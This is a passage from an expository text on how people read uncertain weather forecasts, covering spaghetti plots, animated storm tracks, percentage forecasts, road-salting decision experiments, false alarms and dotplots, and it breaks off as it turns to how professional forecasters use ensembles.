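Adding more lines might help if the problem is that one line looks too important. In the doctoral dissertation *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, Padilla (2018) tested both adding lines and explaining the display, in three experiments with 303 participants.

In the first, 200 students rated the likely damage to a single rig from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). Each student saw maps with 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks. Every map with a track through the rig had an otherwise identical twin in which that track ran through the mirror-image position on the other side of the forecast. Any difference in the ratings between twins therefore came from moving that track.

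| Tracks on the map | Rating with a track through the rig | Rating without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

Going from 9 tracks to 33 reduced the effect by about 30%, but with 65 tracks most of it came back. A student who judged the risk only by the tracks near the rig would have some reason to care about one track out of nine, which is 11% of the forecast. But moving one track out of 65 changed the ratings almost as much, which is hard to justify when that track is only 1.5% of the forecast.

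One reason may be that students who saw more tracks were more likely to think the map showed every path the hurricane could take, which would make a place without a line look safe. When asked later, only 42% of those who saw 65 tracks correctly said the map did not show every possible path, compared with 63% of those who saw nine. In the 65-track group, students who got this wrong also showed a larger collocation effect (1.68 against 1.38). The map design may also have contributed, since Padilla kept all the other tracks away from the rig, and a gap may stand out more in a dense bundle.

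To find out what people were consciously doing, Padilla had 20 students think aloud while they rated nine-track maps. In about 40% of the trials, they relied only on the rig's distance from the centre of the forecast. In roughly a third, they mentioned a track crossing the rig, alone or with something else. Seventeen of the 20 wanted more guidance, including on whether a track through the rig mattered. This was encouraging, because people who use a rule deliberately may drop it when told it's wrong.

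The last experiment gave 80 students that guidance in one of two videos. The shorter one explained how forecasters generate the tracks and that these are only some of the possible paths. The longer one also described the collocation effect and let students practise avoiding it. A track through the rig raised the rating by 1.70 points without a video, 0.96 after the short video and 0.66 after the long one. The students without a video came from the first experiment, which weakens the comparison a little, but the reductions are large.

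After the longer video, 90% of the students correctly denied that a place touched by a track is more likely to be hit than an equally central place that no track touches, but they still rated the damage higher when a track touched the rig. As with explanations of the cone, people could state the rule without fully applying it. Both videos used nine-track maps, so these results don't show how well explanation would work with 33 tracks.

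### Picking out one line

Unlike the students, people arguing in public often have a reason to prefer a particular track, and a chart of many tracks will usually contain one that suits them.

On 1 September 2019, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit harder than expected. By then, the official forecast had the storm turning north along the Atlantic coast. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham replied within about 20 minutes that Dorian would not affect Alabama. Three days later, Trump defended his claim by posting a spaghetti plot from a Florida water agency and writing that "almost all models" had taken the storm through Florida and on to Georgia and Alabama.

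The plot dated from 28 August, four days before the original claim. Only a few of its lines reached Alabama, and they came from different models, so their number was a poor guide to the probability. A note on the chart read, "If anything on this graphic causes confusion, ignore the entire product." NOAA later issued a statement supporting the president, saying its forecasts had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama. The forecasts had indeed shown a small chance of such winds in part of the state, but that is very different from the state being likely to be hit hard.

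Dorian's chart showed the other lines, but people on social media often share one alarming model run by itself. In August 2026, the meteorologist James Spann warned Alabamians about a "cesspool" of hurricane disinformation online and about unreliable long-range forecasts (Blevins, 2026, *Spann warns Alabamians of hurricane disinformation 'cesspool' on social media*).

The problem recurs every season. *A reminder that hurricane season is a marathon, not a sprint*, a post from an earlier year on the hurricane blog The Eyewall, describes a typical case. The main run of the GFS, the leading American global model, forecast a major storm near Florida 13 days ahead. The 30 or so members of the ensemble based on the same model did not agree on the storm's path or strength. Many took it out to sea and a handful into the Gulf. The main run could still have been right, as The Eyewall says, but it was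 only one of many possibilities.

Alarming runs are easy to find because there are so many runs to choose from. The GFS produces four main runs a day, or about 120 a month. If each had just a 3% chance of showing a catastrophe somewhere on the Gulf coast two weeks ahead, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such picture in a month would be

$$1 - 0.97^{120} \approx 97\%$$

Successive runs aren't really independent, and the 3% is invented. Still, someone who looks through every run and posts only the worst will rarely lack an alarming one, whatever the real risk. Showing the whole ensemble beside the alarming run would help, but the person posting it may not want to.

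### Moving tracks

If people fix on individual lines, perhaps the lines shouldn't stay on the screen. Jessica Witt and Benjamin Clegg, psychologists at Colorado State University, and their colleagues have tested displays in which small squares they call "zoomies" move quickly from the storm's position to the coast, each along its own possible path. In the early experiments, 18 squares crossed the screen in about a seventh of a second, too fast for viewers to follow each one.

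In a first study, reported in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues asked 40 students to decide whether to evacuate a town. With a cone, evacuations dropped sharply between towns just inside its edge and towns just outside it. With moving tracks, they declined more gradually, which is closer to how the risk changes. But students evacuated towns at the centre of the forecast 94% of the time with the cone and only 72% of the time with moving tracks. A display could therefore make people more careful at the edge of a forecast but less careful at its centre.

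The later experiments by Witt and Clegg complicate that finding. Eight students completed the one that repeated the evacuation task, and they evacuated about 95% of towns well inside the cone's boundary with either display. Outside the boundary, they evacuated 39% of towns with moving tracks and 8% with the cone. The moving tracks' disadvantage at the centre had mostly disappeared, but as the forecast became more uncertain, central evacuations still fell from 98% to 93% with moving tracks, while they rose from 93% to 97% with the cone.

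The fall is arguably the more sensible response. When the possible paths spread over twice as much coast, the storm is about half as likely to hit any one town near the middle. Whether the town should still evacuate depends on how bad it would be to leave unnecessarily or to stay and be hit. The experiment shows that moving tracks weakened the containment effect, but it can't show which display led to better decisions, because the instructions said that both mistakes were expensive without giving figures.

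In another of the experiments, students chose how many miles of coast to evacuate. When the forecast was most certain, they chose nearly 27 miles (43 km) more with moving tracks than with the cone. The researchers' model implies a gap of only about 11 miles when the forecast was least certain.

Movement made little difference. Witt and Clegg compared moving tracks with 18 still lines along the same paths, using 39 students. Evacuation rates were similar near the centre and farther out, and fell with distance in much the same way. The only clear difference was that moving tracks led to somewhat fewer evacuations when the forecast was very uncertain. The benefit over the cone apparently comes from showing separate paths, which an ordinary spaghetti plot also does.

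Moving tracks would still be worth having if they removed the collocation effect, since a square that has left the screen can't overlap a town. Witt and Clegg couldn't test this because they didn't record whether a path crossed the town. In their last experiment, with 17 students, they coloured some squares red for a severe storm and the rest orange for a moderate one. Students evacuated more towns when the nearest square was red, which shows that people can take in a second kind of information from the same display. This is useful if a storm would be stronger on some routes than on others.

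Most of these students lived in Colorado, where hurricanes are not a local worry. Witt, Clegg and colleagues therefore compared 22 students there with 20 at the University of West Florida in Pensacola, in *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*. About six months earlier, the Florida students had learned from Hurricane Sally that places outside the forecast cone can still be hit. Pensacola was just outside the cone three days before landfall, but Sally then turned, came ashore about 30 miles to the west and closed the campus for ten days.

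The lesson doesn't seem to have changed how they read the cone's edge. With the cone, the Florida students evacuated 78% of the towns inside it and didn't evacuate 79% of those outside. They switched from evacuating to not evacuating at the edge, however wide the cone was. The Colorado students switched somewhat farther out. With moving tracks, both groups' decisions changed more gradually with distance. The Florida students may have been more reluctant to order evacuations, perhaps because they had lived through false alarms, and two small groups at different universities can differ in many other ways. But the result doesn't support the idea that people learn to read the cone correctly by living with hurricanes.

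Newsrooms may not adopt animated displays quickly. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of about 900 online articles found only 75 charts showing uncertainty. In a workshop for the same study, 11 data journalists mostly preferred simple, familiar charts with some explanation, partly because elaborate ones take too long to produce.

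### One outcome at a time

A display can also show possible outcomes one after another, each in its own frame, rather than as tracks that move across the screen together. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested this approach with 288 people online in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. The questions were about the amount of a chemical in sea water samples, but they resemble ones people ask about weather forecasts.

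One group saw a new sample every 0.4 seconds. A second saw error bars, each a vertical line covering 95% of the samples, and a third saw violin plots, shapes that are wider where values are more common. For questions about a single chemical, such as how often it exceeded some level, the three groups did about equally well on most tasks. When the values varied widely, people who watched the changing samples were worse at estimating the average, with typical errors of 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars. The error bars had the average marked on them, which gave that group an advantage.

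People who watched the frames were far more accurate than the other two groups when comparing chemicals. When asked how often there was more of B than of A, they were off by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, while the other groups were off by 35 to 63 points. With three chemicals, the average errors were 14 points for those who watched the frames and 36 or 37 for the others.

Part of the reason is that two separate ranges don't contain the answer. If A and B follow bell-shaped distributions, with averages μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, then

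$$P(B > A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In two of the tests, B averaged 5 units more than A, and both had a standard deviation of 15. When the two varied independently, B was larger 59% of the time. When they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.95, B was larger 85% of the time. The error bars had the same lengths and the same gap between their centres in both cases. Anyone watching frames could see that B was nearly always a little above A.

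Forecasts have the same problem. An emergency manager can't work out from separate rainfall ranges for two towns how often the eastern town will get more rain, or how often both will flood on the same night. Showing each possible outcome whole keeps that information, as a spaghetti plot does by drawing each possible storm path in full.

The frames did well, but a printed sentence such as "B is larger in 85% of samples" would probably have worked better than all three charts. Sequences of outcomes are most useful when nobody knows in advance which comparison the viewer will want to make. They also take time to watch. People in the study typically watched 89 frames per screen, or about 36 seconds of animation, which is a long time for one picture in a television forecast.

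### Fewer tracks, chosen carefully

Drawing every member can produce a tangle of lines, and Padilla's results with 65 tracks suggest that adding tracks doesn't always help. Le Liu and colleagues instead tried drawing a small sample of the ensemble, chosen to keep the tracks legible while preserving the forecast's overall pattern. They also tried scattering hurricane symbols over the storm's possible positions at a given time, with numbers for its strength.

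Witt and Clegg report that the symbols raised people's estimates of damage at the centre of the forecast but did not convey the risk farther out. They suspect that viewers treated the patch of symbols as a container. If so, the containment effect can occur without a drawn boundary, as long as the marks are close enough together to suggest one.

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a small sample loses. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, they showed people global temperature projections from 22 climate models, or from nine of the 22. They chose the nine models closest to nine evenly spaced positions between the lowest forecast and the highest.

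When the forecasts spread evenly across the range or split into two clusters, people who saw all 22 lines identified the pattern more reliably than those who saw nine. For the models' real projections, the difference was small and uncertain. The method of choosing the nine also changes what density means. The highest forecast is one line in 22, or about 5% of the full set, but one line in nine, or 11%, of the sample. Anyone who counts lines will think the extremes are more than twice as likely as the full set implies. (A small sample can also miss a rare outcome altogether, which this method avoids by always including the highest and lowest.)

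### Several forecasts on one chart

Climate charts like these combine different models, so they have the same problem of unequal lines as a mixed spaghetti plot. Charts that combined different models' COVID-19 forecasts had it too. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) had 1,200 Californians rate the danger of the pandemic on seven-point scales in October 2020, before and after seeing one of 16 charts of deaths in the state. Charts with six or more models' forecasts raised the ratings more than the other forecast charts did.

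The increase was only about 0.13 of a point, and a chart with no forecast raised the ratings by almost the same amount. Whether the chart showed total or weekly deaths mattered more. Charts of total deaths, which can only go up, increased people's sense of risk, while charts of weekly deaths, which were falling at the time, had little effect on average. There was no correct rating to compare the answers with, so the study shows that the choice of chart changes how worried people are, but it can't show which chart informs them best.

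Zou and colleagues' first experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, compared the charts of 22 and nine lines with shaded bands covering the middle 95% of forecasts, with or without a darker band for the middle 50%. Participants picked the picture that matched the pattern of the forecasts, a task with a right answer. They generally did better with the lines, and the advantage was largest when the forecasts were evenly spread. In that case, people who saw 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who saw both bands.

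People who saw bands tended to assume that most of the forecasts lay near the middle, even when the forecasts fell into two clusters. The cone encouraged the same mistake with Irma. But the test probably favored the lines, because the answer pictures for the whole chart were also made of lines, and people may have just matched pictures that looked alike.

The second experiment used thicker or less transparent lines for forecasts that deserved more weight. Among 796 people, this made little consistent difference to how well they recognised the overall pattern. Fading did affect what they thought possible. When the faintest lines had about a quarter of full opacity and the forecasts formed two clusters, people were 23 points less likely to accept the highest forecast as a realistic upper limit. Oddly, the effect was smaller and less certain when the faintest lines were fainter still. Only 2%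 of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most of those who discounted them had probably seen them. Varying the thickness had no clear effect on judgements of the upper limit.

A faint line could be a good way to mark a forecast as unlikely, if the forecast really is unlikely. Zou and colleagues gave more weight to forecasts with many others close by and faded the isolated ones. They chose this rule because it was easy to calculate, not because agreement proves a forecast right. The rule could be dangerous on a real chart. Before Hurricane Otis, it would probably have faded the few experimental ensembles that showed the danger. Weights based on each model's past errors would be safer and would help with the mixed charts of hurricane tracks, but the experiment did not test them.

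## Percentages and ranges: what readers understand and how well they decide

Instead of a picture, a forecaster can give numbers, such as a 30% chance of rain or a temperature between 36 and 46°F. Whether readers understand the numbers and whether they make better decisions with them are separate questions, sometimes with different answers.

### 30% of what?

A percentage is a share of some set, called the reference class. For a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the reference class is days with a forecast like tomorrow's, and it rains on about 30 of every 100 such days. Many people instead think the 30% means that it will rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

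Murphy and colleagues concluded in 1980 that people know what a 30% chance of rain means but not exactly what the 30% refers to, according to Mylne's *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), a research review for the UK's Met Office. In 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what it refers to. New York was the only city where a majority chose the share of days, while the Europeans tended to think it would rain for 30% of the time. Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols found the same confusion in 2009. In a 2020 study by Fleischhut and colleagues, most German respondents still thought the percentage referred to the area or the time, according to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021).

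Over ten days that each have a 30% chance of rain, someone who reads the forecast correctly expects about three wet days. Someone who thinks the 30% is a share of the day expects about seven hours of rain every day. Thinking it is a share of the area does less harm to an ordinary resident, because if rain were certain to fall on 30% of a county and nobody knew which part, each resident's chance of getting wet would still be 30%. But an official who needs the whole county to stay dry would wrongly conclude that this was impossible.

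Juanchich and Sirota argued in 2019 that awkward wording in earlier studies had made the right answer hard to recognise. When they offered the answer that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority of people chose it. An ensemble's percentage is the share of its simulations that predict rain, though this equals the real chance of rain only if the ensemble is calibrated.

Replacing the number with words makes a forecast less clear. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and "possible" to mean either about 5% or about 55%. How people interpret a phrase also depends on the event. Mylne reports that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15%.

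### A range mistaken for a day's high and low

People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day are making the deterministic construal error. They read a display of uncertainty as if it showed one definite outcome or quantity. Savelli and Joslyn found this error by accident in experiments they published in 2013.

Researchers gave people a forecast of the daytime high and the night-time low, each with a range that had an 80% chance of containing the real temperature. A bracket marked the top and bottom of each range, with the best forecast in the middle, and a prominent key explained every number. When the researchers asked for the most likely temperatures, some people gave the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. In all, 36% thought the bracket showed how the temperature would rise and fall over the day.

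Savelli and Joslyn tried to fix the drawing by using broken lines, then a bar with blurred ends, both of which design experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around, put the key inside the forecast, and added a separate line joining the day's high to the night's low. None of these changes helped much. When they replaced the bracket with a single temperature and a plus-or-minus figure, people still reached the wrong answer, even though they now had to do arithmetic to get it. When they replaced the drawing with words and numbers, 94% correctly identified the high and the low.

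Specialists also make this error when reading forecast maps. In a study by Gerst and colleagues, specialists in emergency management, farming, water and energy looked at seasonal temperature outlook maps. Grey areas showed the probability of near-normal temperatures, but almost half of the specialists thought grey meant that temperatures would be normal. In an older study of rainfall outlooks, most of the emergency and water managers thought a deeper colour meant extremely heavy rain, when it meant that a wet season was more likely.

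Most experiments couldn't detect this mistake, because researchers tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* recommends starting with an open question about what people think they are looking at.

Despite these misreadings, the ranges were useful. People who saw a range imagined a narrower spread of possible temperatures than people who saw only a single temperature. The range also helped them decide when to issue a freeze warning. In an earlier study, though, most people couldn't explain such a range accurately in their own words. Mistaking the bracket for the day's high and low led to worse decisions, but overall people decided about equally well with the bracket and the written version.

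### When protection is worth its cost

To judge whether a forecast improves decisions, researchers need to know what the right decision was. Most use a simple rule. Suppose protection costs C, and going without it leads to a loss of L if the bad weather comes. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p, which is pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

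$$C < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $6,000, the threshold is one sixth, or about 17%.

| Chance of freezing | Average cost without salt | Cost with salt | Average price of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 20% | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 30% | $1,800 | $1,000 | $800 |
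| 50% | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Mistakes close to the threshold add little to the expected loss, so a person can make many of them and still do fairly well. The rule also assumes that protection works completely. If salt prevented only half the damage, the threshold would double to 33%. It assumes, too, that the percentage is calibrated. In the earlier example of the coastal town, the ensemble gave a 0.6% chance of a gust above 120 km/h when the true chance was 11%. A port with a threshold of 5% that followed the rule would have left its cranes unsecured.

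People's thresholds differ, which is a good reason to publish the percentage and not only a warning. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists*, cite a survey that asked emergency managers how likely a storm would have to be before they started to prepare. About 30% said 50% and about 35% said 70%, so no single warning level could suit both groups. By the rule, a manager who waits for 70% is acting as if the storm would cost only 1.4 times as much as the preparations. That may be right for some managers, but the survey doesn't show whether their thresholds matched their costs.

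### Salting the roads

In experiments Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012, students managed a road-maintenance company with the costs shown in the table above. LeClerc's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the design in detail. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, students saw a forecast low, chose whether to salt the roads, and then learned the actual temperature. The average forecast error was about 3°F for half the nights and twice that for the other half.

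One group saw only the forecast temperature. A second also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth got a recommendation from a computer program that applied the 17% rule. LeClerc scored the decisions by their average cost at the stated probabilities, so luck did not affect the scores. The table covers the 150 students who had the accurate forecasts first. Its last two columns cover nights close to the threshold.

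| Forecast shown | Cost per night above the best strategy | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was below 17% | Didn't salt when it was 17% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, they salted more often on nights that called for salt (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others, who couldn't see that the risk had risen, salted less often.

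But the percentage made students less cautious just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was 17 to 23%, those who saw it left the roads unsalted more often than those who didn't, perhaps because a one-in-five chance sounds like something that won't happen. Of the 155 students in the percentage and frequency groups, including those who had the poor forecasts first, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The few who gave a percentage as their cut-off averaged about 31%, nearly twice the right figure. Students who saw the percentage still did better overall because they recognised the higher risks, where a wrong choice is expensive.

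Even the best group did much worse than a student would have done by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. That would have cost only about $38 a night more than the best strategy, and every group's average extra cost was at least five times that. The prize money may partly explain this. Salting every night left exactly $24,000 in the budget, and students received real cash only for amounts above $24,000, so risking a night without salt could win them a few dollars and couldn't lose them any. All the groups had the same incentive, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the experiment is weak evidence that people are reckless by nature.

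The benefit also depended on people's early experience with the forecasts. Among the 134 students who started with the inaccurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference. Even after the forecasts improved, these students trusted them less and made worse decisions. Percentages may help people little if they first see them during a run of inaccurate forecasts.

Students given only advice followed it for about three nights on average before giving up, although following it every night was the best possible strategy. LeClerc's second experiment tested whether it helped to explain either the arithmetic behind the 17% or why the rule saves money in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or reduced the average cost. In a third experiment, the average cost was between $1,034 and $1,054 a night when the advice came with a percentage or a frequency, compared with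 $1,121 for the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but nobody in that experiment saw the percentage without the advice, so the percentage may explain the whole improvement.

### False alarms

A forecaster who follows the rule will often warn of things that don't happen. If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of warnings that prove false is 100% minus the average probability on the days with a warning. Warnings issued at a probability of 17% are therefore false about five times in six. For a disaster so severe that people should protect themselves at a probability of 1%, 99 out of 100 warnings issued at that probability will be false.

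Weather services worry that people will ignore warnings after false alarms, and one proposal is to warn only at higher probabilities. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this proposal with the salting task, and the figures here come from LeClerc's dissertation. Salt still cost $1,000, but the penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Depending on the group, the advice program recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Temperatures fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

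| Advice to salt starts at | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezes without advice to salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the students' decisions, their trust or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the percentage chance of freezing to the 20% advice cut the average cost from $1,050 a night to $991 and made students follow the advice more closely. Their trust also rose, but that difference could have been due to chance.

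The experiment did find a cry-wolf effect. Students whose program raised the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted it least. But the share of warnings that were false ranged only from 53% to 68%. Decisions and trust might change more if a real service cut its false-alarm rate from 90% to 20%.

Trust was a poor measure of the quality of the advice. On average, people most trusted the program that waited until 40%, which missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Always following its advice would have cost about $1,138 a night, compared with $920 for the 20% program. A survey that measured only trust could therefore favour the warning service with the worst advice.

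### One very cold night

The most worrying result in LeClerc's dissertation concerns a rare event. In another version of the task, the temperature could fall to 0°F (−18°C) or below, where only a special salt would work. It cost $2,000, and the penalty for not having it when it was needed was $12,000. The task built up to a single night, on which 286 students faced a 10%, 17%, 24% or 31% chance of such cold.

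Some students saw only the forecast temperature, which ranged from 6°F for the lowest risk to 2°F for the highest. Others also saw the risk as a percentage. A third group saw how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When the chance was 31%, this group was told that the odds were 13.5 times greater than usual.

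| Chance of 0°F or below | Bought special salt: temperature only | With a percentage | With odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Students who saw the percentage were by far the least likely to protect the roads. With a 31% chance of a $12,000 penalty, fewer than a third of them bought the special salt. They may have read 31% as "probably not", whereas a forecast of 2°F is obviously close to 0°F.

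Based on the payoffs, special salt seems to have been the better choice whenever the chance of the $12,000 penalty was above about 8%. An ordinary freeze was practically certain that night, so the sensible alternative was regular salt at $1,000. Special salt cost $1,000 more and removed the risk of the penalty, which puts the threshold at one twelfth. At a 10% chance, regular salt would have cost $2,200 on average and special salt $2,000. LeClerc uses 17% as the threshold here too, and concludes that seeing the odds made students overreact at 10%. With the 8% threshold, the students who saw the odds were closer to the best decision at every level of risk.

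This result doesn't make odds the right format for everyday use, because on the ordinary nights of the same experiment, students who saw odds made worse decisions than those who saw percentages. Odds also leave out the baseline risk, and 13.5 times a tiny risk can still be tiny. The result comes from one decision by each student, with only about 24 students in each cell of the table, but the gap between 29% and 83% is too large to attribute to chance.

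Tornado studies have had broadly similar results. When researchers replaced the usual warning area with a map coloured by probability, people were more likely to protect themselves where the chance was above 50 or 60%. The map made little difference at lower probabilities, even though protection against a tornado is worthwhile far below 50%.

### Plotted spread and the forecaster's confidence

An ensemble may leave out some of a forecaster's reasons for doubt, such as poor data from a remote region, but the forecaster can add them in words. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use both the ensemble and the forecaster's comments.

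The 90 participants, recruited online, decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $6,000. The forecast was a quantile dotplot, a chart that stacks dots above a temperature scale, with each dot representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so three dots at or below freezing mean a 15% chance of a freeze.

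The researchers worked out the forecast temperature at which each person switched from sending blankets to withholding them. For bell-shaped forecasts with spread σ, the best switching point is

$$T = 32 + 0.97\,\sigma$$

in degrees Fahrenheit. For a spread of 2°F that is about 33.9°F. In the first experiment the spread was always 2°F. With only the dots to go on, people took slightly too much risk. When the chart came with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in it, people sent blankets at higher temperatures, and the lower the confidence, the higher the temperature.

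A second experiment, with another 90 people, also varied the spread, using 1, 2 and 3°F, which moves the best switching point from about 33.0 to 34.9°F. People became more cautious as the spread grew, roughly as they should have. Stated confidence still affected their decisions, but less strongly and less consistently than the plotted spread. When the stated confidence was low, 32% to 41% of people, depending on the spread, took more risk than they had with no confidence note.

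The pattern reversed when the researchers asked how trustworthy the forecasts were. Trust closely followed the stated confidence and hardly responded to the spread. People apparently judged the risk from the dots but relied on the wording when deciding how much to trust the source.

"Low confidence" has no agreed numerical meaning, so nobody can say whether participants adjusted by the right amount. The switching point should rise by about one degree if the label meant that the real spread was 3°F instead of 2°F, but by much more if it meant that the forecast might be several degrees too warm. Every participant also saw the plain charts first, so practice could explain part of the difference between charts with and without a confidence note. Practice can't explain the differences between high, medium and low confidence, because those appeared in random order.

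### Dots and error bars

Padilla and colleagues chose dots because earlier studies had found that people made better decisions with them than with error bars. The salting problem illustrates why. Suppose two forecasts each have a spread of 2°F, one centred on 33°F and the other on 34°F. An error bar covering 80% of the possibilities runs from about 30.4 to 35.6°F for the first and from 31.4 to 36.6°F for the second. Both bars include the freezing point, but the chance of freezing is 31% in the first case and 16% in the second, so salting is warranted only in the first. On a quantile dotplot, a reader would count six dots at or below freezing for the first forecast and three for the second.

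*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes two experiments that support this. Greis and colleagues asked people to combine readings from sensors that disagreed. People who saw dots or full probability curves gave more weight to the reliable sensors than people who saw ranges did. Those who saw single values tended to simply average the readings. Fernandes and colleagues asked people when they would leave for a bus. Dotplots were among the best displays, although a short text with a percentage did about as well in some conditions.

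Error bars do well at a different task, reading values off a chart. Bannister, Blackwell and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections*, showed 380 people ten pictures of the same 15 climate models and asked them to read off the average, lowest and highest warming. "Dot plots" and box plots came out best, and heat maps did badly. Their "dot plots" have a dot at the average and a bar for the range, so they are effectively error bars. Hullman and colleagues had also found error bars best for estimating an average. Error bars are good for reading a value that the chart marks, which is compatible with the finding that stacked dots are good for judging the chance of crossing a line that the chart doesn't mark.

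Readers sometimes don't need a picture. In a shipping task with uncertain ice thickness, three kinds of chart and a plain sentence such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick" led to similar decisions. With wildfire maps, colour led to better decisions than text did, but only when people were short of time.

### How strong is the case for percentages?

The broadest assessment is *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review that identified 327 studies. It concludes that ordinary people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that well-presented probabilities generally improve decisions. It also recommends putting a number beside any verbal expression of chance. Mylne calls the evidence overwhelming, but the Met Office review draws heavily on Ripberger and colleagues, so it isn't separate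 confirmation.

The salting experiments support that conclusion for everyday risks, but the review's wording makes it sound stronger than it is. According to Mylne, nearly all the studies found better decisions, more trust "and/or" better understanding, so a study could be counted for a gain in trust alone. That shouldn't count as a success, because people in LeClerc's false-alarm study trusted the worst advice most. The condition about good presentation also makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on the presentation. On the very cold night, a clear and accurate percentage led people to worse decisions than the temperature alone did.

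Many of the experiments used students, but this may matter less than it seems. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that ranges also helped a wider group of people, and that the advantage didn't depend on education. Farmers in Zimbabwe with little or no formal mathematics schooling learned to choose crops better by spinning a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or dry year. But in their Florida study, Eicher and colleagues found that adding chances of landfall to hurricane graphics mostly made little difference.

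Research on other kinds of risk can fill only some of the gaps. Craig, Taylor and colleagues, in *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, examined 17 earlier reviews and found that most concerned health. Those reviews favour icon grids and bar charts, and contain little about the box plots and shaded bands common in climate forecasts. A patient also usually makes a medical decision once and can ask a doctor, whereas someone in charge of salting roads has to decide every night.

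Small stakes are a more serious limitation. A student who played the salting game perfectly earned about $5 to $10, while a family deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane may face a large bill, a long drive and several days' lost pay. LeClerc notes that about 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008. A percentage forecast might have persuaded some of them to leave and reassured others, and a game played for a few dollars can't show which effect would have been larger.

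Rare catastrophes are hard to study with games like these because most players never experience one. If a disaster had a 1% chance each night, about 30% of players would get through all 120 nights without seeing it. Those players would finish with more money if they never protected themselves, and they would learn to ignore the risk.

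## How professional forecasters read ensembles

Professional forecasters know what an ensemble is, use one every day and soon find out how accurate it was. Even so, many lean on a favoured run, distrust probabilities they can't trace to a physical cause, or wait for more certainty than an ensemble can give. There are good reasons for some of these habits, but they suggest that lack of training isn't the only reason people misread uncertain forecasts.

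### From 50 members to one forecast

Suppose an ensemble gives an 80% chance of more than 50 mm of rain in a mountain valley. Forecasters compare the ensemble's members with radar and satellite images, look at other models, and correct for the model's known faults. For example, a coarse model can't represent narrow bands of heavy rain, so forecasters often take a high probability of 50 mm to mean a high probability of some larger amount, such as 75 mm. They then settle on a figure and decide how sure they are of it.

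In the United States, forecast values and forecasters' doubts about them have often been published separately. When the National Research Council examined the system in 2006, the National Weather Service's digital forecasts gave single values for most quantities up to seven days ahead. Forecasters explained their doubts in a separate technical note, the Area Forecast Discussion, which often had too many abbreviations for outsiders to follow.

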